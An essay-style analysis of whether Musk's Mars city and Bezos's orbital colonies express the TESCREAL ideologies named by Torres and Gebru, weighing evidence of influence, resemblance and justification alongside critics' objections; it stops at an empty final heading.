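# Torres and Gebru's Claim That Musk's and Bezos's Space Plans Express TESCREAL Ideology

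## The two space plans and the meaning of TESCREAL

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Torres and several writers who adopted the term also use it to explain Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars and Jeff Bezos's plan for colonies in orbit.

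The second claim goes further than the first. Gebru and Torres's joint 2024 paper is about AI, and most of the argument about space settlement comes from Torres writing alone or from other people. To judge the second claim, a reader needs to know what Musk and Bezos propose to build, how far they have got, and what the seven TESCREAL movements believe.

### A city on Mars and colonies in orbit

Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and says its eventual purpose is to settle Mars. He wants a city of about a million people there, large enough to survive if ships from Earth stopped arriving, so that civilisation would have a backup. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's board granted him one billion restricted shares that vest in full only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million inhabitants.

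Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, thinks other planets make poor homes. He talks of up to a trillion people living in the solar system, most of them in O'Neill colonies. These are very large rotating space habitats that the Princeton physicist Gerard K. O'Neill proposed in the 1970s and described for general readers in *The High Frontier* (1977). His largest design paired two cylinders, each several kilometres across and about 32 kilometres long, with towns and farmland on the inner surface and mirrors to bring in sunlight. O'Neill planned to build the colonies mostly from lunar material, which an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would throw off the Moon.

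The rotation stands in for gravity. A body left to itself travels in a straight line, so the wall of a turning cylinder has to push a person standing on its inner surface constantly towards the axis. That push on the soles of the feet feels the same as the push of the ground on Earth, so the wall serves as the floor and "down" is outwards. The acceleration is ω²r, where r is the radius in metres and ω the rate of turning in radians per second, so a full Earth gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared requires one turn every 2π√(r/9.8) seconds. At a radius of 3.2 kilometres, that is just under two minutes. At 100 metres it is about 20 seconds, fast enough that turning one's head could cause nausea, and the pull would be noticeably weaker at head height than at the feet. This is one reason O'Neill's habitats are so big.

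Musk's plan for a city on Mars and Bezos's plan for orbital habitats differ in more than location. Mars has solid ground and ice to melt, but its gravity is about 38 per cent of Earth's and engineers cannot change that. The builders of an orbital habitat would have to supply everything, including the soil, but could choose the gravity, the climate and the distance from Earth. They could also keep adding habitats, while Mars has limited surface area, so Bezos can talk of a population a million times that of Musk's city. Earth's role differs too. Musk's settlement would matter most if Earth failed, while Bezos wants to move heavy industry into space so that Earth can remain the best place to live.

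### Where the plans stand in late 2026

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 at a record valuation of $1.77 trillion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes an initial offer of about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135, or about $75 billion in total, and states that Musk would keep roughly 83.6 per cent of the votes afterwards. His personal beliefs therefore bear on the company's direction far more than a chief executive's usually do.

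Mars is much more prominent in SpaceX's statement of purpose than in its business plan. The company's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a set of marketing documents for the same offering, gives the mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". But the growth strategy for the space business is to carry more payload per launch and establish a lunar economy. The prospectus later lists manufacturing on Mars and passenger transport there, along with asteroid mining, among markets with long-term potential. SpaceX thinks it could compete for $28.5 trillion in total annual sales, of which it assigns $26.5 trillion to AI and $370 billion to space. Fortune noted in June that the prospectus sets no date for people to reach Mars. The company was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights in 2028 at the earliest, on Starship, a rocket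 that was still in testing.

By then Musk had already put the Moon first. In a post on X on 8 February 2026, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), he wrote that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the moon". He thought this possible in under ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. He argued that trial and error would be faster on the Moon, because ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months and take six months to arrive, while ships to the Moon can leave every ten days and arrive in two days (the figures are from the same post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority*, 2026). Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026) reported that he still meant to start on a Martian city within five to seven years. The share prospectus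 also calls the Moon "a stepping stone to establishing a civilization on Mars", a passage highlighted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (2026). Even so, this is a considerable delay, since not long before he had promised to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*.

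The US government was also giving priority to the Moon. The Space Review described a December 2025 executive order that calls for an American Moon landing by 2028 and the start of a permanent outpost there by 2030, and mentions Mars only in passing. SpaceX holds a NASA contract for a lunar lander and was under pressure to speed it up, so the change of plan suited its largest public customer, whatever other reasons SpaceX may have had.

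In July, Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, though he admitted that this was a rather outrageous figure given that only a dozen or so had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). His nearer-term plans are more commercial. In August he told investors about factories on the Moon that would make satellites, after a quarter in which the launch business lost $542 million (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The satellites would do AI computing in orbit, and a lunar mass driver would launch them. The mass driver is O'Neill's device, although Musk prefers planets. Doménech (2026), in *The dark side of Starship’s success*, judged in October that SpaceX was concentrating Starship on its Starlink internet satellites and on orbital data centres rather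 than on returning people to the Moon.

Blue Origin's programme also focuses on the Moon. NASA gave it a contract for a second crewed lander in 2023, with a first flight due around the end of the decade. Early in 2026 the company suspended its short suborbital flights to concentrate on taking crews to the Moon (Wicho, 2026, *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*). On 7 November NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of cargo deliveries for a Moon base. Osmonbekov adds that Blue Origin and two smaller firms share a further $1.3 billion for tasks such as testing communications and surveying the surface with drones, and that a Blue Origin subsidiary, Honeybee Robotics, will work on lunar power.

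No part of that work is an orbital colony. O'Neill's scheme began with lunar material, so a lander is a sensible first step towards it, but it is equally sensible for any company that wants NASA's money. In late 2026 both men are building much the same thing for much the same customer, and the hardware is weak evidence of which distant future, if any, it is for.

### The seven movements

Gebru is known for research on bias in algorithms. She co-founded Black in AI and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Torres writes on human extinction and the history of ideas about it. Torres was for many years a longtermist, and now writes about longtermism, the final "L" in TESCREAL, after rejecting it.

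Torres proposed the acronym, whose letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared, while writing a paper with Gebru on why AI companies want AGI. They kept having to explain that the same people belonged to several movements, and repeating this for each person made the draft unmanageable. In a conversation that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave the example of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, expects a technological singularity, has close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Gebru was at first interested more narrowly in the influence of eugenics on AI, and said she had not known what cosmism was until they read the first book on AGI. Torres explained the acronym to general readers in June 2023,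 and the paper, which traces the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

Torres calls transhumanism, the first term in the acronym, the backbone of the bundle. Transhumanists think people should use technology to radically change human bodies and minds, for instance to live indefinitely or acquire new senses. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, a libertarian movement around the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988 and which closed in 2006. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to push technological change beyond human understanding, at a moment they call the Singularity, and they think this will bring about most of what transhumanists hope for.

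Rationalism here means the community that grew up around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to train themselves to avoid errors in reasoning, and many have concluded that AI is the most important thing to reason about. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the 2024 paper, that movement took shape in Oxford around 2011 and focused first on global poverty.

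Cosmism and longtermism have the most to do with space, and "cosmism" can mean two different things. Russian cosmism began in the late nineteenth century with Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who believed that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had died, and to settle other worlds to make room for them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out much of the basic theory of rocket flight, was also a Russian cosmist. Modern cosmism is the programme that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", published in 2010 as *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Goertzel expects people to merge with machines, upload their minds if they wish to leave biology behind, spread to the stars and eventually re-engineer space and time. His manifesto is about the future of minds, and many of the uploaded ones would live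 in virtual worlds, which makes it more radical than a plan for families to live and farm inside cylinders in space.

Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" to mean Goertzel's version, as Torres said at the Truthdig event while noting the term's longer history. The two versions are not entirely separate, because *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, traces the whole movement's roots to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as well as to eugenics. Those roots would not make someone who shares Fedorov's enthusiasm for space a cosmist in the acronym's sense.

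The boundaries between the ideologies in the acronym are uncertain. Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism. Ozy Brennan, a critic of the term, calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan also includes the settlement of space among Extropian beliefs, but Torres's short definitions of Extropianism do not include it.

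Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the overriding one. Longtermists reason that humanity might last another billion years on Earth, and far longer if it spread among the stars, so most of the people who could ever live would live in the future. If future lives count as much as present ones, a small improvement in future people's prospects can outweigh a large benefit to people now. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2019 that someone comparing two actions could often, as a first step, ignore their effects over the next hundred or even thousand years.

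Longtermists therefore worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Space matters to them because a settlement elsewhere might outlive a disaster on Earth, and because it contains the matter and energy to support many more people. Bostrom calls the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could reach and use the cosmic endowment, and has estimated that it could support as many as 10⁵⁸ future people if they are digital. The weaker form of longtermism doesn't require anyone to leave Earth, and a person could hold it and work on preventing pandemics.

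Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, defines a TESCREAList in two ways. Early on, the word means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means anyone with links to more than one of the movements. The second definition is much looser, since a person can have links to a movement through friends or donations without sharing its beliefs. Torres's examples under this looser definition include Musk but not Bezos. The others are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

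## The case that the plans express TESCREAL ideology

### Who connects the movements with Mars and with Bezos

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper is mainly about AGI, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, does not mention space. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists eight current and former billionaires whom the paper connects with the movements. The list includes Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, but not Bezos. Globaia's digest counts Musk as a longtermist because he called a longtermist book a close match for his philosophy. Neither Jaiswal's summary nor Globaia's digest mentions Mars.

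Space appears in the paper as the place where the movements' imagined future would happen. Gebru and Torres complain that this future makes present suffering look small. Morris's *What is TESCREALism?* quotes a passage in which they combine phrases from longtermist writers to make the point that even a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" if it did not endanger a "vast and glorious" future among the stars. The passage is about people harmed by the AI race, not about rockets.

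The connection with Mars appeared in print almost a year before the paper. Anjana Ahuja's Financial Times column of May 2023, which Today in the Markets reposted, mentioned Musk's wish to colonise Mars just after quoting an email from Torres about posthumans who colonise the universe and re-engineer galaxies. In a 2025 conversation published by Jacobin, the journalist Doug Henwood suggested that Musk's interest in Mars was "totally part of this too", and Torres answered "Absolutely", according to the transcript on ZNetwork. Torres said that Musk sees Mars as a stepping stone to the rest of the galaxy and then the rest of the universe, and that by establishing self-sufficient colonies there, he might do more than anyone else alive to bring the TESCREAL utopia closer.

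Torres did not name Bezos in that conversation, or in an interview for the magazine Tribune the same year, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025). When Midlane asked about ambitions in the tech industry beyond making money, Torres replied that capitalist ideology explains a large part of what drives the people who run Google and Amazon, and that utopian ideologies are "the other half of the explanatory picture" for the industry. This remark is about Amazon's leaders in general and has no bearing on Blue Origin.

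One of the acronym's two inventors makes the claim about Musk, but the claim about Bezos comes mainly from writers who adopted the acronym or who make a similar argument without it. The novelist Charles Stross made the link to Bezos in a Scientific American essay in December 2023, and the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker discusses Bezos at length in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025).

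### From eugenics to a duty to settle space

Torres's argument begins with the eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, a method that would have taken many generations. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, thought humanity could go further and transcend itself as a species. Genetic engineering then offered a faster method. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals would choose to enhance themselves or their children, and they regard modern transhumanism as part of it.

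Modern cosmism extends the same ambition from the body to everything else. Torres told Midlane that Goertzel asked why anyone would stop at re-engineering humanity when they could re-engineer the universe. Torres also thinks that re-engineering humanity and expanding into space depend on each other. Torres told Henwood that people probably could not colonise space without radically altering their bodies, uploading their minds or building an AGI to go instead. Space, in turn, would provide the material for planet-sized computers on which vast numbers of digital people could live.

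This step fits Musk's plan less well than Torres's talk of stepping stones implies. A city of a million ordinary people on Mars would be a detour for someone who believed that only posthumans or machines could settle the galaxy. It makes more sense for someone who wants humans to survive there as they are, or who hasn't decided what should come after.

The argument so far describes what some people want to do. Longtermism adds a reason why they ought to do it, which Torres finds in total utilitarianism, the theory that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. On this theory, a population of a trillion is a hundred times better than a population of ten billion with equally good lives, even though nobody in it is happier. Under total utilitarianism, people matter as containers of value, as Torres put it to Henwood, and it is a loss when someone who would have been happy never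 comes into existence.

Settling space makes N enormous. At the Truthdig event, Torres compared Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible future people with the 1.3 billion who now live in multidimensional poverty, a measure of deprivation in health, schooling and living conditions such as water and housing. Even an action with one chance in 10⁴⁸ of securing the larger future would, on average, secure ten billion lives, several times the number of people in poverty. Torres therefore told Midlane that longtermists have a "moral imperative" to colonise space as quickly as possible and fill it with computer simulations.

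Torres acknowledges that a person can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, and some longtermists think preventing disasters matters more than creating extra people. The duty to settle space follows only from the more demanding version of longtermism, and only if creating happy people is good in itself, which many philosophers reject.

### Bostrom's arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste"

The classic statement of this reasoning is Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", published in *Utilitas*. Bostrom begins by observing that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy, and asks how many lives humanity loses by not having reached them yet.

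Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion (10¹⁰) biological people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if each person lived for a hundred years, roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives would begin and end every second. He rounds this to 10¹⁴, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of about a hundred trillion potential lives.

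The numbers are far larger if people can live as computer programs. Bostrom supposes that advanced technology could use the power of one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. A century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should give safety far more priority than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. Suppose that a settled universe would flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1 per cent of its value, the same as the expected loss from a 1-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity never gets there. Reaching the stars a century earlier would be worth no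 more than reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Bostrom adds that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since those people might live long enough to benefit from the new technology.

So when Torres speaks of a duty to colonise "as quickly as possible", they leave out the conclusion of one of longtermism's founding texts. Their description better fits the accelerationists, who want to build advanced AI without delay. Torres said at the Truthdig event that accelerationists and AI "doomers" imagine much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Someone who accepted Bostrom's figures but thought haste added almost nothing to the danger could reasonably want to go fast.

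Bostrom's conclusion gives some support to Musk's plan, because a Martian city that could outlast a catastrophe on Earth would reduce certain existential risks. A longtermist would still have to ask whether spending the same money on something else, such as preventing pandemics, could reduce such risks more. The conclusion gives much less support to Bezos's plan to move heavy industry into orbit so that Earth stays pleasant. That might be a good idea, but Bostrom's argument gives no special reason to do it.

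The two visions also differ in scale. According to UnHerd (2021), Bezos contrasts his trillion people (10¹²) with the ten billion that Earth could support at most. Torres's figure of 10⁵⁸ is 10⁴⁶ times that trillion. Globaia credits the figure to "Astronomical Waste", but it comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers the whole cosmic endowment rather than one supercluster.

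Dividing Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ by Bezos's trillion exaggerates the difference, because a trillion is the population at one time and 10⁵⁸ counts all future lives. If a trillion people lived in the solar system for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be ten million generations and 10¹⁹ lives. Bostrom's total is still 10³⁹ times larger. Most of the remaining gap comes from other stars and digital minds, which Bezos's plan doesn't include.

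Around a single star, though, Bezos's trillion people would be a hundred times the biological population that Bostrom assigned to an average star. Bezos evidently thinks a much larger population would be good, and a critic of total utilitarianism could fairly question him about that. But people have also welcomed population growth for economic, religious and patriotic reasons, so this view doesn't make him a longtermist.

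### Influence, resemblance and justification

The claim that the plans "express" TESCREAL ideology could mean that the movements influenced Musk and Bezos, that the plans resemble what the movements want, or that the ideology serves to justify the plans and the fortunes that pay for them. Writers on the subject move between these meanings, often within a paragraph, although each meaning needs its own evidence.

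Influence is the hardest to establish. For AI, Gebru and Torres use people and money to link the movement to DeepMind, an AI company. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, DeepMind's founders secured his investment after the institute's 2010 conference, and Musk was another early backer. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg also suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the title of Goertzel's book. Torres's remarks about Mars in the 2025 interviews include no comparable evidence about how SpaceX began.

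The dates also complicate the case. Musk founded SpaceX a year before "Astronomical Waste" appeared and eight years before Goertzel's manifesto, so neither can have inspired the company, though they may have affected how he later explained it. The Extropians were active early enough to have influenced both Musk and Bezos, but O'Neill published his designs for orbital colonies more than a decade before the Extropy Institute opened.

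It is much easier to show that the plans resemble TESCREAL ideology. Torres defines the core of TESCREAL as a future in which posthumans spread beyond Earth and colonise the accessible universe, and a permanent settlement on another planet would be an early step towards that future. Bezos's plan has more in common with Extropianism than with cosmism. Globaia lists "boundless expansion", the belief that growth has no natural limit, among the Extropians' principles, and an opinion piece on Common Dreams quotes Bezos rejecting a cap on energy use because it would mean "a life of stasis".

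Resemblance alone proves little. Anyone who wants people to live in space will agree with the cosmists about the first few steps, whether their motive is science, national prestige or selling launches. Even Morris, who admires the paper, thinks the link it draws between eugenics and these movements' wish to expand through the universe is its least developed part and "maybe strained", since imagining progress seems natural to human beings. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if it extended to features peculiar to the movements, such as replacing humans with digital minds.

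Torres and Gebru mostly argue that the ideology gives billionaires a way to justify their choices. Torres told Midlane that longtermism appeals to the very rich because it offers a "superficially plausible moral excuse" for ignoring poverty and pursuing pet projects such as colonising space. As an example of where this reasoning can lead, Torres cited the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had written that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with Torres, made the same case about wealth and space settlement. Gebru called the ideology a secular religion that suits billionaires because it gives them the task of saving humanity without requiring them to give up their money. Her example at the Truthdig event was Musk, who could regard a racial discrimination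 case at his factory as minor compared with the fate of humanity.

This plausibly explains why the ideas are popular with rich people, but it is in tension with the claim about influence. Torres said that longtermism excuses what billionaires "want to do anyway". If Musk would have wanted to go to Mars anyway, longtermism does not explain why he wants to go, even if he finds it useful when he talks to investors or critics. The two claims are compatible if the ideas came later and strengthened a wish he already had. Showing this would require evidence that he changed his plans, or was able to persist with them, because of the ideas.

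### How Stross, Becker and Genovese extend the case

Stross's Scientific American essay does claim that science fiction influenced both men. He blames a list of billionaires' projects on the books they read when they were young, starting with Musk's plan to colonise Mars and Bezos's preference for 1970s designs for orbital habitats. He argues that American science fiction carried political assumptions that its readers absorbed, and he mentions the frontier myth, the racism of the influential magazine editor John W. Campbell, and enthusiasm for eugenics. He thinks TESCREAL contains the same ingredients, and he includes Russian cosmism among its sources, by way of Tsiolkovsky and the early Soviet space programme.

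But if Stross is right, the movements need not have influenced Musk or Bezos. One boy who read about space colonies in the 1970s might grow up to found a rocket company and another to join the Extropians, and their goals would be similar because they had read the same books. Stross's essay is therefore better evidence for a shared source than for TESCREAL's influence on the space plans. He supports the claim about justification more directly, since he thinks the ideology lets billionaires present their hobbies as necessary for humanity's survival.

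In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, a Guardian article, Becker writes that Musk's dream of Mars and Altman's forecasts of superintelligence are "central to the tech billionaires' worldview". He considers it a mistake to treat Musk's and Bezos's plans as distractions from the damage that high-tech capitalism does now, as the Common Dreams piece does. The disagreement matters because the billionaires could use the plans as a distraction without believing in them. If Becker is right, critics should expect Musk to spend money on Mars even when it doesn't benefit him commercially, whereas he would only need to give speeches if the plans were a distraction.

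In *More Everything Forever* Becker calls the shared outlook an ideology of technological salvation. Its adherents reduce every problem to a technical one, expect growth to continue forever, which is good for their companies, and feel entitled to ignore ordinary limits, including moral ones. This description fits Bezos better than the seven-part acronym, because a person can believe in endless growth without a view on uploading minds. Becker objects that growth would soon exhaust the new supply too. If energy use rose by 3 per cent a year, it would increase a hundredfold in about 156 years. His account supports claims of resemblance and justification for both men, but because his category is broader, it provides less evidence about transhumanism or longtermism in particular and would also include many ordinary business leaders.

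In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, the anthropologist Genovese compares today's billionaires with the Russian cosmist tradition. In the 1920s, Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik physician and novelist, had people exchange blood, hoping to make them healthier and bind them together as comrades. Genovese contrasts this "comradely exchange" with infusions of young people's blood, which customers have bought for $8,000 to $12,000. The modern version keeps the technology of life extension but replaces the collective purpose with a market. Genovese judges that Musk has "visibly pursued several cosmist goals".

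"Pursued" is a careful word, since someone can pursue a cosmist goal without having heard of cosmism. Genovese's comparison is strong evidence that the plans resemble cosmism, but weak evidence that cosmism influenced them. It also concerns Russian cosmism, whereas the C in TESCREAL refers to Goertzel's version. A city for a million paying settlers would also take people into space, but Fedorov wanted to go there to make room for the resurrected.

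## Objections to the grouping and the replies

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Critics of the term TESCREAL mostly argue about AI and seldom mention Musk's and Bezos's space plans. Their objections still matter here, because TESCREAL can explain those plans only if the seven movements it groups together have something definite in common.

Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, distinguishes people's beliefs from the premises of their debates. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will be among the most important technologies, and that humanity's intelligent descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares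 them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Outsiders need a name for such shared premises, and Brennan grants that TESCREAL can be one.

Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the TESCREAL ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the movements. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, made a similar objection when he joked, "I've never in my life met a cosmist," adding that he was apparently great friends with them.

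Gebru and Torres can reply that they claim the movements overlap, not that all their members agree. According to Jaiswal, they acknowledge in their paper that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views. At the Truthdig event, Gebru pointed to the conferences that the groups all attend, in addition to their shared membership. In the 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres compares the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another, and concedes that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, though the most influential ones often do. Two academic papers that discuss the concept, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) and *Whose Safety?* (2026), also describe the groups as distinct but overlapping.

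This answers Habryka's objection fairly well. Globaia's digest of the paper lists five leading figures each for Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, but only Goertzel for cosmism, so it isn't surprising that Habryka hasn't met a cosmist. Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI, which is a good reason to include him in a history of AGI but a weak reason to think that cosmism explains anyone's interest in space.

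This reply answers Brennan less well, because Torres also calls the bundle "a single entity extended across time" in a 2023 essay and attributes one "fundamentalist belief" in technology to everyone from the doomers to the accelerationists. Still, Brennan lists spreading across the stars among the shared premises, so even a hostile critic accepts that this wish is common in the circles Torres describes. But a shared premise cannot explain why Musk founded a rocket company while Yudkowsky, who also held it, worked on AI.

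### The charge of conspiracy theory

Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, and James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticized the grouping more harshly in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of Gebru and Torres's objections to the ideas and to the billionaires. But they think Gebru and Torres use the acronym to present mutually exclusive doctrines as a Silicon Valley cabal's plot, and ignore each movement's progressive wing. They returned to the subject in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times*, about left-wing alternatives to "bourgeois futurism."

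The critics have plenty of historical evidence. Hughes is a democratic socialist, whereas the Extropians were libertarians. Historians trace transhumanism partly to early twentieth-century socialists, including Bogdanov, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier likewise find that transhumanists have held a variety of political ideologies since then. The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism* describes the Izborsky Club, a Russian nationalist group that admires Stalin's way of modernising and promotes cosmism as an alternative to the libertarianism it sees in Silicon Valley. This example is evidence against connecting the billionaires with Russian cosmism, but not against the acronym itself.

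Torres accepts that transhumanists hold varied views. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, recalled that when he edited a transhumanist magazine, many of the people involved were ordinary liberals. Torres agreed, and added that some transhumanists are Mormons. But Torres said TESCREAL is meant to capture the movements' techno-utopian vision and to "gesture at the worst aspects of that", which have become the most influential. Torres also said Hughes has had only minor influence compared with Bostrom.

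That is a fair answer if the question is who has power. But if Torres chose the term to pick out the worst parts of these movements, finding objectionable views under it is unsurprising, and a critic still has to show that a particular billionaire took up those parts and not the others.

The word "conspiracy" is too strong for most of the argument, since a conspiracy theory alleges secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres rely largely on published papers, known donations and public conferences. Torres came closer to alleging a conspiracy when telling Sirius that longtermists try not to mention their actual goals in public because some of those goals would be bad publicity. Whether or not this is true of longtermists, it doesn't describe Musk, whose company stated its hopes for consciousness among the stars in the documents for a share sale.

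### Other strands in the history

In May 2026 Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the objection about omissions.

Gebru had given a better answer at the Truthdig event three years earlier. She said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had not belonged to the bundle. In her account, their field later merged with it through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. So she recognised a second strand, though she thought the people in the bundle had come to set its direction. Another strand is older. Globaia's timeline includes the 1955 proposal that launched artificial intelligence as a field. The researchers who wrote it already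 wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and 33 years before the Extropy Institute opened.

Lazar's objection is stronger when applied to space, because people were building rockets for missiles, spy satellites and national prestige, and hoping to settle space, long before the movements in the acronym existed. Brad Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, a critique of the moral case for leaving Earth, calls today's version of that hope New Futurism. He describes it as a mix of "astrofuturism", the older belief that humans are destined to settle the cosmos, and a newer faith in data and computing. He applies the term to both Musk and Bezos. His account fits Bezos better than TESCREAL does, because it can include someone who inherited O'Neill's hopes but has no particular interest in AGI or posthumans.

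### What origins can prove

Even a complete history would not settle whether the plans are good. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it. Similarly, Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society cannot show that it is wrong to want longer lives, let alone to settle Mars.

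Some critics do judge ideas by their origins. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* reports that some AI ethics researchers think the influence of TESCREAL ideas undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on aligning AI with human values. To support that conclusion, they would also need to show that the research itself is faulty. The same kind of argument can be used against Gebru and Torres. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian postmillennialism, the doctrine that Christ will return after a long age of improvement on Earth. If this ancestry doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, then transhumanism's roots in eugenics don't by themselves refute transhumanism.

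A genealogy can still be evidence. If people believe something only because an unreliable source told them, learning about the source removes their reason for believing it. A genealogy can also show where to look for old assumptions that have survived. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists are pervasive in these communities, and that they quote objectionable statements by leading members. Their claim is about the present, and the history only makes it more plausible. Some of the evidence is old, though. According to Globaia, the mailing-list messages in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence date from 1996. A genealogy is also the right kind of evidence about what caused someone to hold a belief, which is the question when Torres says that ideology drives a space programme.

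Critics could link Bezos's colonies to transhumanism through Bernal, a Marxist. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal described hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people. He also proposed replacing most of the human body with machinery. One of O'Neill's designs is called a Bernal sphere. But O'Neill's colonists have ordinary bodies and raise families on farmland, so the idea had lost its transhumanism before it reached Bezos. Bezos's colonies do descend from Bernal's, but this is almost no evidence about whether Bezos wants posthumans.

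James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Stross's article that the billionaires it attacks have done a great deal to advance society. SpaceX has made launches cheaper by landing and reusing its boosters, and people on Earth benefit from the satellites. This counts against dismissing the space companies as pure fantasy. But Pethokoukis's defence has the same weakness as the attack based on eugenics, because Musk's success with boosters doesn't show that a million people should live on Mars.

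### Longtermists on Mars and shelters

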